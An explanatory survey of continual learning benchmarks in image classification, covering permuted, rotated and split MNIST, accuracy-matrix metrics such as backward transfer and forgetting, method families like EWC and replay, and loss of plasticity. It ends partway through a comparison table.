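# Benchmarking continual learning across many image datasets: what permuted and rotated MNIST can and cannot show

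## What does a continual learning benchmark measure?

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages, where the data in each stage differ from those before and the model should keep what it learned earlier. In ordinary training, all the data are available from the start, and the training procedure draws small random batches from the whole collection, so every kind of example recurs throughout training. In continual learning, few or none of the earlier examples are still available when the later ones arrive.

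When an artificial neural network is trained on one task and then on a second, with no examples of the first, its accuracy on the first collapses, often after only a little of the new training. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 and called it catastrophic because people forget far less in comparable conditions. Few had expected it to be so severe. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes a new task makes to a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, but they don't. Each training step moves the weights toward lower error on the current data, and nothing in the step keeps them near the values that worked for the earlier data. The network's size is not the cause, because the same network learns both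 tasks when their examples alternate. Companies mostly work around this by retraining from scratch on all the data, old and new, which is expensive.

To measure forgetting, researchers train a network on a series of tasks. A task is one segment of the training data, which the network learns before the next segment arrives (papers also call it a context, a session or an experience). During each task, the network trains only on that task's data, plus any small store of old examples the method may keep. The researchers keep a separate test set for every task, so they can check at any point how well the network still performs on earlier ones. Real data seldom have such clean breaks between tasks, but researchers use them because they show exactly when forgetting occurred.

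### Many tasks from one set of digits

The easiest way to get a series of tasks is to make them all from a single dataset, and for years that dataset was usually MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of gray pixels, 784 numbers in all, with a label from 0 to 9. The standard split has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, or about 6,000 and 1,000 per digit. One training image, a handwritten 3, can illustrate three ways to make tasks from this dataset.

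For permuted MNIST, a researcher draws one random reordering of the pixel positions and applies it to every image in the task. If the reordering moves the pixel in row 10, column 14 to row 3, column 22, it does so in every image. A 3 then looks something like television static to a person, but its label is still 3. The next task uses a new reordering of the same images. A fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, so it can learn the shuffled digits as easily as the originals. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) could therefore treat all the permuted tasks in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* as equally difficult, though each needs a different solution.

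Rotated MNIST instead turns every image in a task by the same angle. Our 3 might be turned 40 degrees in one task and by a different angle in the next. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used fixed angles between 0 and 180 degrees. The label is again 3 in every task, and the pen strokes stay intact.

Split MNIST keeps the images unchanged and divides the digits into separate tasks. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version, which has five tasks: 0 against 1, 2 against 3, and so on up to 8 against 9. Our 3 appears only in the second task. The same method works on any dataset with enough classes. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small color photographs into tasks, such as ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five.

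Two results on "permuted MNIST" can differ by a factor of sixty in the amount of data per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built 20 tasks with 1,000 training examples each and trained the network on each example once. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2020) uses 23 tasks with 10,000 examples each. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (Van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) uses ten tasks, each with the full training set of 60,000 images. It also adds a blank border to bring the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so each permutation shuffles 1,024 positions.

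### The accuracy matrix

Most later work records results the way Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed. After the network finishes each task, the researchers test it on all $T$ tasks, including those it has not reached yet. The results form a $T \times T$ table, where the entry $A(t,i)$ in row $t$ and column $i$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$. The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, the entries below the diagonal show the accuracy on earlier tasks after further training, and the last row shows the accuracy on every task after the final one.

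Final accuracy is the average of the last row:

$$\text{Final accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A(T,i)$$

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. It is negative when later training did damage and positive when later training helped:

$$\text{Backward transfer}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left[A(T,i)-A(i,i)\right]$$

Forgetting, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, starts from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task before the last stage of training:

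$$\text{Forgetting}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left[\max_{t<T}A(t,i)-A(T,i)\right]$$

Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 30 | 12 |
| After training on task 2 | 92 | 95 | 25 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 80 | 94 |

Final accuracy is (60 + 80 + 94) / 3 = 78%. Accuracy went from 90 to 60 on task 1 and from 95 to 80 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−30 − 15) / 2 = −22.5 points. Forgetting is slightly larger, at (32 + 15) / 2 = 23.5 points, because accuracy on task 1 first rose to 92 while the network was learning task 2. Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting from each task's highest earlier accuracy so that it would include gains that were later lost.

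The entries above the diagonal measure forward transfer, which is how much training on earlier tasks improves accuracy on a later task before the network trains on it. If an untrained network would score 10% on every task, the gain is 20 points on task 2 and 15 on task 3, or 17.5 on average.

Why bother with anything beyond final accuracy? Consider two networks, each with two tasks behind it. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other scores 100% and 0%. Both average 50%, yet the first has forgotten everything and the second, as van de Ven and colleagues point out in their review, is completely rigid. The missing piece is learning accuracy, the average of the diagonal, which in the three-task example is (90 + 95 + 94) / 3 = 93%. The definitions tie the numbers together:

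$$\text{Final accuracy}=\text{Learning accuracy}+\frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{Backward transfer}$$

In the example, 93 − (2/3 × 22.5) = 78. The same arithmetic helps in reading published tables. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network, with no protection against forgetting, on rotated MNIST with 20 tasks. With one pass over each task's data, it ended at 53% accuracy with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it ended at 43% with a backward transfer of −40. Learning accuracy must therefore have been about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The extra passes taught the network each task much better, but the added forgetting outweighed that gain.

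Some papers also criticize the forgetting measure. It counts a fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 40% to 30% as ten points each, although the first network has lost a ninth of its accuracy and the second a quarter. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) therefore defines a relative rate of forgetting alongside the usual one. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises the subtler objection that the measure can count confusion between similar classes as forgetting. Suppose a network learns to recognize 3s and later learns 8s. It will now label some of the 3s it used to get right as 8s, because 8 has become a possible answer. A network trained on both from the start would also mix up a few of them. It seems fair to call only the excess errors forgetting, but the formula doesn't separate them from the rest.

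These measures are still in common use. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) applies them almost unchanged to language models. The sign convention varies between papers, though. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which is backward transfer with the sign flipped, so lower is better.

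### Why accuracy needs a ceiling

Whether 78% is a good score depends on what the same network would have reached if trained on all three tasks at once. If it would have reached 95%, learning in sequence lowered its accuracy by 17 points, but if it would have reached 79%, the loss was only one point. Researchers call the result of training on everything together the joint baseline and use it as a ceiling. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, computed it with the same basic network and the same total number of training steps as in the sequential runs, but drew each batch from all the tasks.

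Raw accuracy can greatly exaggerate how much worse a method does on one dataset than on another. One method they tested stores 100 examples of each class and mixes them into later training. When the network had to choose among all the classes, this method reached 88.8% on Split MNIST and 37.6% on Split CIFAR-100, a difference of 51 points. The joint baseline differed by almost as much, 48 points, with 98.2% on the digits and 49.8% on the photographs. Measured against that baseline, the method did only slightly worse on the photographs, falling 12 points short compared with 9 on the digits.

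A lower baseline is useful too. Van de Ven and colleagues also trained a network on the Split MNIST tasks one after another with no protection against forgetting, and it ended at 19.9% accuracy. That is almost exactly what a network would score if it got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong, so the result isn't evidence that the network remembered earlier tasks, even though it is about twice what guessing among ten digits would give.

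One can fold the floor and the ceiling into a single figure. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, describe a forgetting ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{A-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{random}}}-1$$

The score is 0 when the network matches the joint baseline and −1 when it does no better than a random classifier. With chance accuracy at 10% for the digits and 1% for the photographs, the replay results above score about −0.11 and −0.25.

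Joint training is treated as the upper bound by convention, and continual learning methods sometimes exceed it. On rotated MNIST with a single pass over the data, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's joint baseline reached 83% accuracy, while their method, which uses stored examples to block any update that would raise the error on earlier tasks, reached 86%. Joint training is a good measure of the network's capacity, but it is not necessarily the best way to train the network in a given number of steps.

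### Heads and scenarios

When a network is tested on an image from an old task, the answers it can give depend on its output layer, which has one unit for each possible class. A single-head network has one output layer for all tasks. On Split MNIST that layer usually has ten units, so the network has to identify our 3 from among ten digits. A multi-head network has a separate output layer for each task, and the tester supplies a task label that selects the layer. For our 3, the network then chooses only between 2 and 3, so guessing scores 50% instead of 10%. Chaudhry and colleagues note that if each task held a single class, the task label would give away the answer.

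Van de Ven and Tolias proposed sorting experiments by what the network has to work out at test time, because the layout of the output layer doesn't capture everything that matters. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each input belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the task but doesn't need to know it, because all tasks share the same labels. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told the task either, and it has to choose among all the labels as new ones are added. Van de Ven and colleagues write the functions to be learned as $X\times C\to Y$, $X\to Y$ and $X\to C\times Y$, respectively, where $X$ is the set of inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the set of labels within a task.

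Any MNIST variant can be used in any scenario. The first two rows below follow van de Ven and Tolias, and the third applies the same logic to rotation.

| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Given the pair, is this its first or second digit? | With the pair unknown, is this a first or a second digit? | Which of the ten digits is this? |
| Permuted MNIST | Given the shuffle, which digit is this? | With the shuffle unknown, which digit is this? | Which digit is this, and which shuffle? |
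| Rotated MNIST | Given the angle, which digit is this? | With the angle unknown, which digit is this? | Which digit is this, and which angle? |

Permuted and rotated MNIST fit most naturally in the domain-incremental column because the ten labels never change and hardly anyone wants to know which permutation or rotation was applied to an image. The class-incremental version of permuted MNIST with ten tasks needs a hundred output units. Split MNIST is mostly used as a task-incremental test, called "multi-headed", or as a class-incremental one. Its domain-incremental version is a little unnatural because, with the usual pairs, the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, so 0 and 2 count as the same class.

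"Single-head" is an incomplete description because it covers both of the table's right-hand columns, which can differ greatly in difficulty. A network without separate heads can also still use the task's label, for instance by switching off a different set of hidden units for each task. Any report of results should state the scenario prominently, because the same method can score near the joint baseline in one column and near the floor in another.

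In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task it faces, so training a separate network for each task avoids forgetting entirely. To justify its use, a shared network must therefore do more than avoid forgetting. It must outperform a set of separate networks of the same total size, which it can do only if what it learns on one task helps with another.

### The main families of methods

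Regularization methods leave the data alone and restrain the weights. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. After the network has learned task A and arrived at weights $\theta^*_A$, training on task B minimizes

$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary error on task B. The sum runs over every weight $\theta_i$ in the network, and $d_i=\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}$ is how far that weight has moved from its old value. Each term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value. The spring's stiffness is $F_i$, an estimate of how much the weight mattered for task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and two weights each move by 0.5. If $F_i$ is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the first move adds 1.25 to the penalty and the second adds 0.0125,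 so training on task B will mainly change weights like the second.

The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher information for a weight measures how much the network's log-probability for a label changes when that weight changes slightly, squared and averaged over the data of task A. EWC uses it for a Bayesian reason. It represents what the network learned from task A as a probability distribution over weights, and approximates that distribution with a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*_A$. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the full matrix would be far too large to store. This treats the weights as independent, which they are not. With more than two tasks, the original method adds one such penalty for each earlier task. The same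 diagonal formula appears in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026).

EWC can do poorly on easy tasks if the strength of its penalty, $\lambda$, is too small. The network fits an easy task almost perfectly, so the sensitivities shrink toward zero and the penalty for changing the weights becomes weak. Van de Ven and Tolias found that on Split MNIST they needed values of $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than researchers typically try. With those values, EWC did well on the task-incremental version, where several earlier reports had found that it did poorly. Some disagreements in this literature are probably due to differences in how wide a range of $\lambda$ researchers searched.

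Replay methods store a few examples from each task, or train a second network to generate imitations, and add these to the batches for the new task. The network then minimizes its error on both old and new data, much as it would in joint training but with far fewer old examples. Replay requires extra memory and computation, and it can raise privacy problems. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to keep its old patients' scans.

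Weight merging trains a separate copy of the network on each task, usually from a common starting point, and then combines the copies into one set of weights, in the simplest case by averaging them. This needs no data from earlier tasks, but the average of two good networks is not necessarily a good network.

The last family of methods starts from a large network that has already learned general visual features from other images, and freezes it. For each new task, these methods train only a small added module, such as a few thin layers or a set of extra inputs. Sodhani and colleagues class methods that freeze or add parameters as architecture-based, and note that they depend on a strong base network. The frozen weights never change, so they aren't subject to forgetting. But forgetting can still occur in modules that several tasks share, and the method may choose the wrong module at test time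 if it isn't told the task.

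## Where do permuted and rotated MNIST come from, and what are they good for?

EWC made permuted MNIST famous, but Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues had introduced the test three years earlier, in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a network can attach concepts it already has to a new kind of input. They compared this to a Spanish speaker learning Italian, who already knows a similar grammar and mostly has to connect new words to familiar ideas, such as the second person of a verb, without forgetting the Spanish words. To test this in networks, they shuffled the pixels in images of digits. Each pixel means something new after the shuffle, but the digits still consist of pen strokes, so a network with good stroke detectors would only need to relearn which pixels make up a stroke.

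They used only two shuffles, one for the old task and one for the new. They also ran two other pairs of tasks: Amazon reviews of two kinds of product, and reviews paired with digits. On each pair they tried two training algorithms with four activation functions (the function each unit applies to its summed input) and 25 random settings per combination, for a total of 200 networks per pair. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best results on all three pairs. The ranking of the activation functions changed from pair to pair, which was already a good reason not to judge a method on shuffled digits alone.

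The networks handled both shuffles, but Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that they did so by reusing concepts. To reuse them, a network would have to relearn which pixels form a stroke, which would change its first-layer weights. In the best network, those weights looked much the same before and after training on the new shuffle, and the higher layers had apparently adjusted to the scrambled input instead. This is weak evidence against reuse, because it comes from one network judged by eye.

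### The first forgetting results

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same shuffles but didn't take up the question about concepts. They wanted a long series of equally hard tasks, and by their account earlier researchers had managed at most two permutations. Their training curves cover three tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and 20 passes over each task's data. With plain training, performance on the first task collapsed once training on the second began. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved more of the first task, but the network couldn't learn the second properly. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, let the network learn the second task and keep the first.

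In a longer series, EWC's average error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated, while a network with dropout did much worse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had also given the dropout network some help from old data, by stopping its training when its error rose on validation images from all the shuffles so far. They published these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, tested a close relative of EWC on ten permuted tasks. EWC estimates how much each weight matters after a task ends. Synaptic intelligence keeps a running account during training instead. At every step it multiplies the weight's change by the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and the sum of these products, with the sign flipped, is the weight's share $\omega_k$ of the fall in error. The importance of weight $k$ is then

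$$\Omega_k=\sum_{\text{earlier tasks}}\frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the distance the weight moved during the task and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights each moved by 0.5, and one accounts for 0.2 of the fall in error and the other for 0.01. Their importances are about 0.8 and 0.04, so later tasks can move the second weight far more cheaply. On the ten shuffles, this method did about as well as EWC and only slightly worse than joint training.

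The same paper introduced the multi-head form of Split MNIST, according to *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018), which lists several later papers that adopted it. Zenke and colleagues used the usual five pairs of digits, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and ten passes per task. They chose separate heads so that new digits would not disturb the output layer, which means forgetting can occur mainly in the hidden layers. After the last task, the plain network's accuracy on the first two tasks was back at chance (50%). With the penalty, accuracy on those tasks fell only slightly. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) still uses an adapted version of these accuracy curves to explain catastrophic forgetting.

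Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced rotated MNIST a few months later. They picked datasets that differ in how tasks relate to one another. Shuffled tasks have unrelated inputs and the same labels, whereas tasks made from groups of CIFAR-100 classes have similar inputs and different labels. Rotation added a third case, in which the inputs are visibly related. They also made the test harder by using the 20 small tasks and single pass over the data described earlier. The table gives final accuracy and training time on an ordinary processor. GEM (gradient episodic memory) is their own method, which checks each update against stored examples.

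| | Permuted: accuracy | Permuted: time | Rotated: accuracy | Rotated: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 60% | 11 s | 53% | 11 s |
| EWC | 62% | 179 s | 55% | 169 s |
| Separate first layer for each task | 76% | 14 s | 76% | 13 s |
| GEM | 83% | 77 s | 86% | 135 s |

EWC, which had succeeded on the original permuted test, gained two points over a plain network with no protection against forgetting. On the rotated digits, EWC had worse backward transfer, at −19 points against −8 for the plain network. This is probably because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned every method for final accuracy, which gave the plain network a learning rate less than a third of EWC's. The plain network learned each task less well and so had less to forget. With five passes over each task, EWC ended at 61% and the plain network at 43%. The first EWC result therefore holds for networks that train long enough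 to learn each task well, and the claim that EWC works on permuted MNIST is incomplete without the amount of training.

These experiments also bear on Goodfellow and colleagues' original question. In the network with a separate first layer for each task, each shuffle gets its own connections from pixels to features, and all the higher layers are shared. Its backward transfer on permuted MNIST was about −3 points, compared with −20 for the plain network, so higher layers can evidently serve many shuffles if each shuffle has its own first layer. It is less clear whether an ordinary network learns this arrangement by itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that under EWC two shuffled tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared weights near the output. Zenke and colleagues found that with their penalty the important weights were largely uncorrelated between tasks in the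 second hidden layer as well. The networks differed in depth and the two papers measured overlap differently, so the results may not conflict.

### The case for simple tests

These tests are useful partly because they run quickly. The table shows that a 20-task experiment takes between eleven seconds and three minutes without special hardware, so a researcher can repeat it with many random seeds and search widely for good settings. Continual learning needs such repetition more than most fields, since a method's result can depend heavily on its penalty strength or learning rate. Other people's experiments are also easy to rerun, because MNIST is small and standard, and a permuted task is just an order of 784 positions that anyone can regenerate from a random seed. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) reran the EWC experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They confirmed on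 both permuted and rotated MNIST that EWC forgets much less than plain training, though it learns new tasks slightly less well.

Tasks of equal difficulty are harder to make from natural images. Telling a cat from a house is easier than telling two breeds of dog apart, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new classes are harder. Permuting the pixels of MNIST avoids this problem because every pixel order is equally easy for a fully connected network to learn. It also provides practically unlimited tasks, since there are about $10^{1930}$ possible orders.

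Permuted and rotated MNIST also let a researcher change one property of the tasks and keep the rest fixed. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied which weights two tasks share, they shuffled the pixels in a central square of either 8 by 8 or 26 by 26. This changed how similar the tasks were but kept the digits, labels and network the same. With the small square, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. With the large one, they used different weights in the early layers. Researchers can vary similarity in rotated MNIST by changing the angle between tasks. When tasks use photographs of different things, similarity, difficulty and number of examples tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a result.

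A test that takes little compute is also useful for unusual hardware or network designs. *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* calls permuted MNIST a canonical benchmark and uses it on networks whose weights take only two values. One setting controls how strongly the method protects established weights. As it rose from 0 to 1.35, the networks went from forgetting each task to retaining six at once, with accuracies close to the 97.4% that the same kind of network reached on one task alone. This seems a sensible first experiment for checking whether a mechanism has any effect.

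Permuted MNIST is still not representative of the tasks a deployed system would meet. Its tasks lack shared input structure, which keeps them equally difficult but also makes it unusually easy for a regularization method to keep them separate.

### When the network stops learning

Long permuted series are close to ideal for testing one question: whether a network that trains on one task after another eventually loses its ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Loss of plasticity, as they call it, is different from forgetting. Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning. If the weights are instead reset to random values before each task, the network forgets everything but learns the thousandth task as well as the first.

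In the accuracy matrix, forgetting appears within a column, as a fall in accuracy on one task over time. Loss of plasticity appears along the diagonal, as the network learns successive tasks less and less well. A researcher can measure forgetting by comparing the network's scores on the same task, but has to compare scores on different tasks to detect a loss of plasticity. Equal difficulty therefore matters much more for plasticity, since comparing task 700 with task 1 means little if task 700 is harder. Dohare and colleagues also note that the loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks, so the usual five to twenty would probably miss it.

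*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2023 preprint, starts with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network had to learn a series of tasks, each of which involved telling two classes apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. The preprint then uses permuted MNIST to test how general this decline in the ability to learn new tasks is, because the smaller problem made it practical to vary many more conditions.

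Their version has 800 shuffles. The network sees each of a task's 60,000 images once, one at a time, and receives no signal when the shuffle changes. Its score for the task is the share of those images it classifies correctly as they arrive, so faster learning raises the score. The experiment does not test it on old shuffles. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units at first improved from task to task, then declined steadily. Dohare and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. Changing the shuffle after every 10,000, 100,000 or one million images did not change the basic pattern.

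The preprint also describes changes inside these networks. Many units go dead, meaning they output zero for every image. A dead unit passes back no error signal, so its incoming weights stop changing. In the network with the largest learning rate shown, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The weights also grew, and the units' outputs became more redundant. These changes accompany the decline and plausibly contribute to it, but a correlation over time can't show how much each one matters.

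Remedies for forgetting don't necessarily prevent loss of plasticity. Dropout was the best defense against forgetting in Goodfellow's two-task experiment, but over 800 tasks it made the loss of plasticity worse, or at very low rates changed almost nothing. Pulling all weights toward zero helped, and combining this with small random changes to the weights nearly eliminated the decline. Kirkpatrick's equal-strength penalty on all weights failed, but it pulled them toward their values from the old task, so its failure isn't evidence against pulling weights toward zero. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least-used units to random weights, and it did best on the ImageNet series.

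### Use in 2025 and 2026

Research on plasticity still uses the long permuted series. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reproduces the decline in a plain network with the same three layers of 2,000 units, and concludes that replay combined with a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can prevent it. On permuted MNIST, however, the comparison changes the architecture and adds replay at the same time. A plain network with replay would separate the two effects, but it was too slow to run there, so the evidence that both are needed comes from a smaller regression problem. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses the online protocol to test networks whose size changes during training. Its main experiments use 10,000 images per shuffle, and it adds a version with FashionMNIST, which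 contains clothing images in the same format as the digits.

Papers on forgetting now tend to test on harder datasets as well as the MNIST variants. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) study networks that must remember old tasks while withstanding adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. One network generates a separate set of classifier weights for each task, and the tester supplies the task label. They test on permuted and rotated MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and Split miniImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, and conclude that their method resists attacks and retains old tasks on all four.

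Without an attack, rotated MNIST left little room for improvement. The two versions of SHIELD reached 95.6% and 98.3%, and three older methods scored between 96.7% and 98.1%. Only the second version of SHIELD leads on all the accuracy measures, and its backward transfer is −8 points, against −1 or better for the three older methods, although Krukowski and colleagues write that SHIELD beats every baseline on all metrics there. Rotated MNIST could still separate the methods when the test covered resistance to attack as well as memory. Under a strong set of attacks, the three older methods scored 11.9%, 68.8% and 81.6%, while the two versions of SHIELD scored 85.6% and 82.9%. On miniImageNet, SHIELD led clearly even without an attack, at 59.5% and 62.7% against 44.8% for the best older method.

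## Why do methods that fail elsewhere succeed on permuted MNIST?

Van de Ven and Tolias ran EWC on ten permuted MNIST tasks without telling the network which permutation it faced. EWC reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for a plain network and 97.6% for joint training, so it closed 83% of the gap between the two baselines. They also ran EWC on Split MNIST without telling the network which pair of digits an image came from. The network only had to say whether the image showed the first or second digit of its pair. EWC reached 64.0%, compared with 59.2% for a plain network and 98.4% for joint training, so it closed 12% of the gap.

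A method called learning without forgetting showed the opposite pattern. It records how the old network responds to the new task's images, then trains the network to keep giving those responses while it learns the new labels. It reached 71.5% on Split MNIST, better than EWC, but 72.6% on permuted MNIST, worse than using no protection. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute this to the shuffles, which leave the images of different tasks uncorrelated. The old network's responses to the new images then presumably contain little information about the old task. Permuted MNIST therefore favors methods that penalize weight changes over methods that depend on some resemblance between tasks.

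### How confident mistakes overwhelm the penalty

Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal proposed an explanation in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*. It starts from the gradient at the output layer, which determines how each training step changes the scores for the classes. If the network gives class $k$ the score $o_k$ and the probability $p_k$, the gradient of the usual classification error is

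$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k}=p_k-y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training lowers a score whose gradient is positive and raises one whose gradient is negative.

Suppose a single-head network has learned the digits 0 to 4 and now trains on 5 to 9. The first new image is a 9 that looks a lot like a 4, and the network labels it a 4 with probability 0.99. The gradient is +0.99 at the output for 4 and about −1 at the output for 9. The update lowers the score for 4 on an image that resembles a 4, so it will also lower that score on real 4s. If the network had given every class a probability of 0.1, the gradient at the output for 4 would have been only +0.1.

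The penalty that protects the old weights does not depend on the new images. In EWC, its gradient for weight $i$ is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})$, which is zero when the new task begins and grows as the weight moves away from its old value. If the new task's loss has a constant gradient for that weight, the weight moves until the two gradients cancel, so a gradient ten times as large moves it ten times as far.

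Farquhar and Gal argue that with realistic data, confident mistakes make the gradient from the new data many orders of magnitude larger than the penalty's gradient early in training. The network then trains almost as if there were no penalty. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, adds that these early steps carry the weights away from the old solution. The penalty is an approximation that is accurate only near that solution, so by the time it is large enough to affect training, it may pull the weights in the wrong direction.

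Permuted images resemble nothing the network has been trained on, so its predictions should be less confident and the gradients smaller. The penalty should therefore influence training from early on. This argument covers only the output layer, but Farquhar and Gal note that early in training that layer's gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those in the first layers.

### The two-task test

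They checked this with two tasks. In the split case, the network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. In the permuted case, it learned ordinary MNIST and then a shuffled version of all ten digits. They trained it with variational continual learning (VCL), a Bayesian relative of EWC that keeps a probability distribution $q$ over the weights instead of a single value for each. Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, write the quantity that VCL maximizes on task $t$ as

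$$\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_t}\left[\log p(y_n\mid w,x_n)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\right)$$

The sum rewards a good fit to the new data. The KL term, which measures how much two distributions differ, penalizes moving away from the distribution learned on earlier tasks.

Farquhar and Gal trained the network for 120 passes over the first task, then recorded the average size of the gradients in its final layer as it trained on 15 batches of 16 images from the second. They did this 100 times for each case, using a new permutation each time in the permuted case. During the early batches, the gradients from the new data were much larger in the split case, both in absolute size and relative to the penalty's gradients. The paper plots both results but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

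The paper does report how confident the network was. Early in the second task, the mean entropy of its predictions was 0.003 in the split case and 0.453 in the permuted case. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is probably nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With ten classes, entropy then ranges from zero, when the network is certain, to about 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. A network that gave one class a probability of 92% and divided the rest evenly among the other nine would have an entropy of about 0.45, so predictions on permuted digits were still fairly confident on average. In the split case, an entropy of 0.003 corresponds to about 99.97% on one class. The figures are therefore consistent with the explanation, which only requires the network to be less confident on permuted images than on split ones.

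### Missing labels as a rival explanation

A more serious problem is that the test changes two things at once. The second permuted task contains all ten labels, but the second split task contains none of the five labels from the first. Simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, suggests that this difference in labels matters a great deal.

For a single image, the absolute gradients at the ten outputs add up to $2(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. The total is 2 if the network puts all its probability on a wrong class and 1.8 if it assigns all ten classes equal probability, so confidence in a wrong answer makes little difference. The larger difference comes from averaging over a batch, where gradients of opposite sign cancel.

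In a balanced batch, where every label of the new task appears equally often, uniform predictions on a permuted task give each output an average probability of 0.1. Each output is also the correct answer for a tenth of the images, so its mean gradient is zero. In the split case, if the network spreads confident wrong answers evenly over the five old classes, each old class gets an average probability of 0.2 but is never correct, so its mean gradient is +0.2. Each new class gets a probability of zero but is correct for a fifth of the images, so its mean gradient is −0.2. The table also includes the two remaining combinations.

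| Mean gradient at each output | New task has all ten labels | New task has only five new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform predictions | 0 | +0.1 for old classes, −0.1 for new |
| Confident wrong predictions, spread evenly | 0 | +0.2 for old classes, −0.2 for new |

In this simplified calculation, the missing labels create the imbalance and confidence only doubles it. Real gradients don't cancel as neatly, because a weight's gradient also depends on the activity of the hidden unit feeding it, which differs from digit to digit, and because a batch of 16 images is rarely balanced. The measurements can't show how much of the difference came from resemblance between old and new images and how much from missing labels.

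Other experiments help separate the two. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, gave each of ten permuted tasks its own ten labels, so the network had to choose among 100 classes. In one version they added outputs as new classes arrived, and in another they trained all 100 outputs from the first task. The table gives EWC's final accuracy in their second version and in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, with a plain network's accuracy in parentheses.

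| | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels in every task | 94.3% (78.5%) | 64.0% (59.2%) | van de Ven and Tolias |
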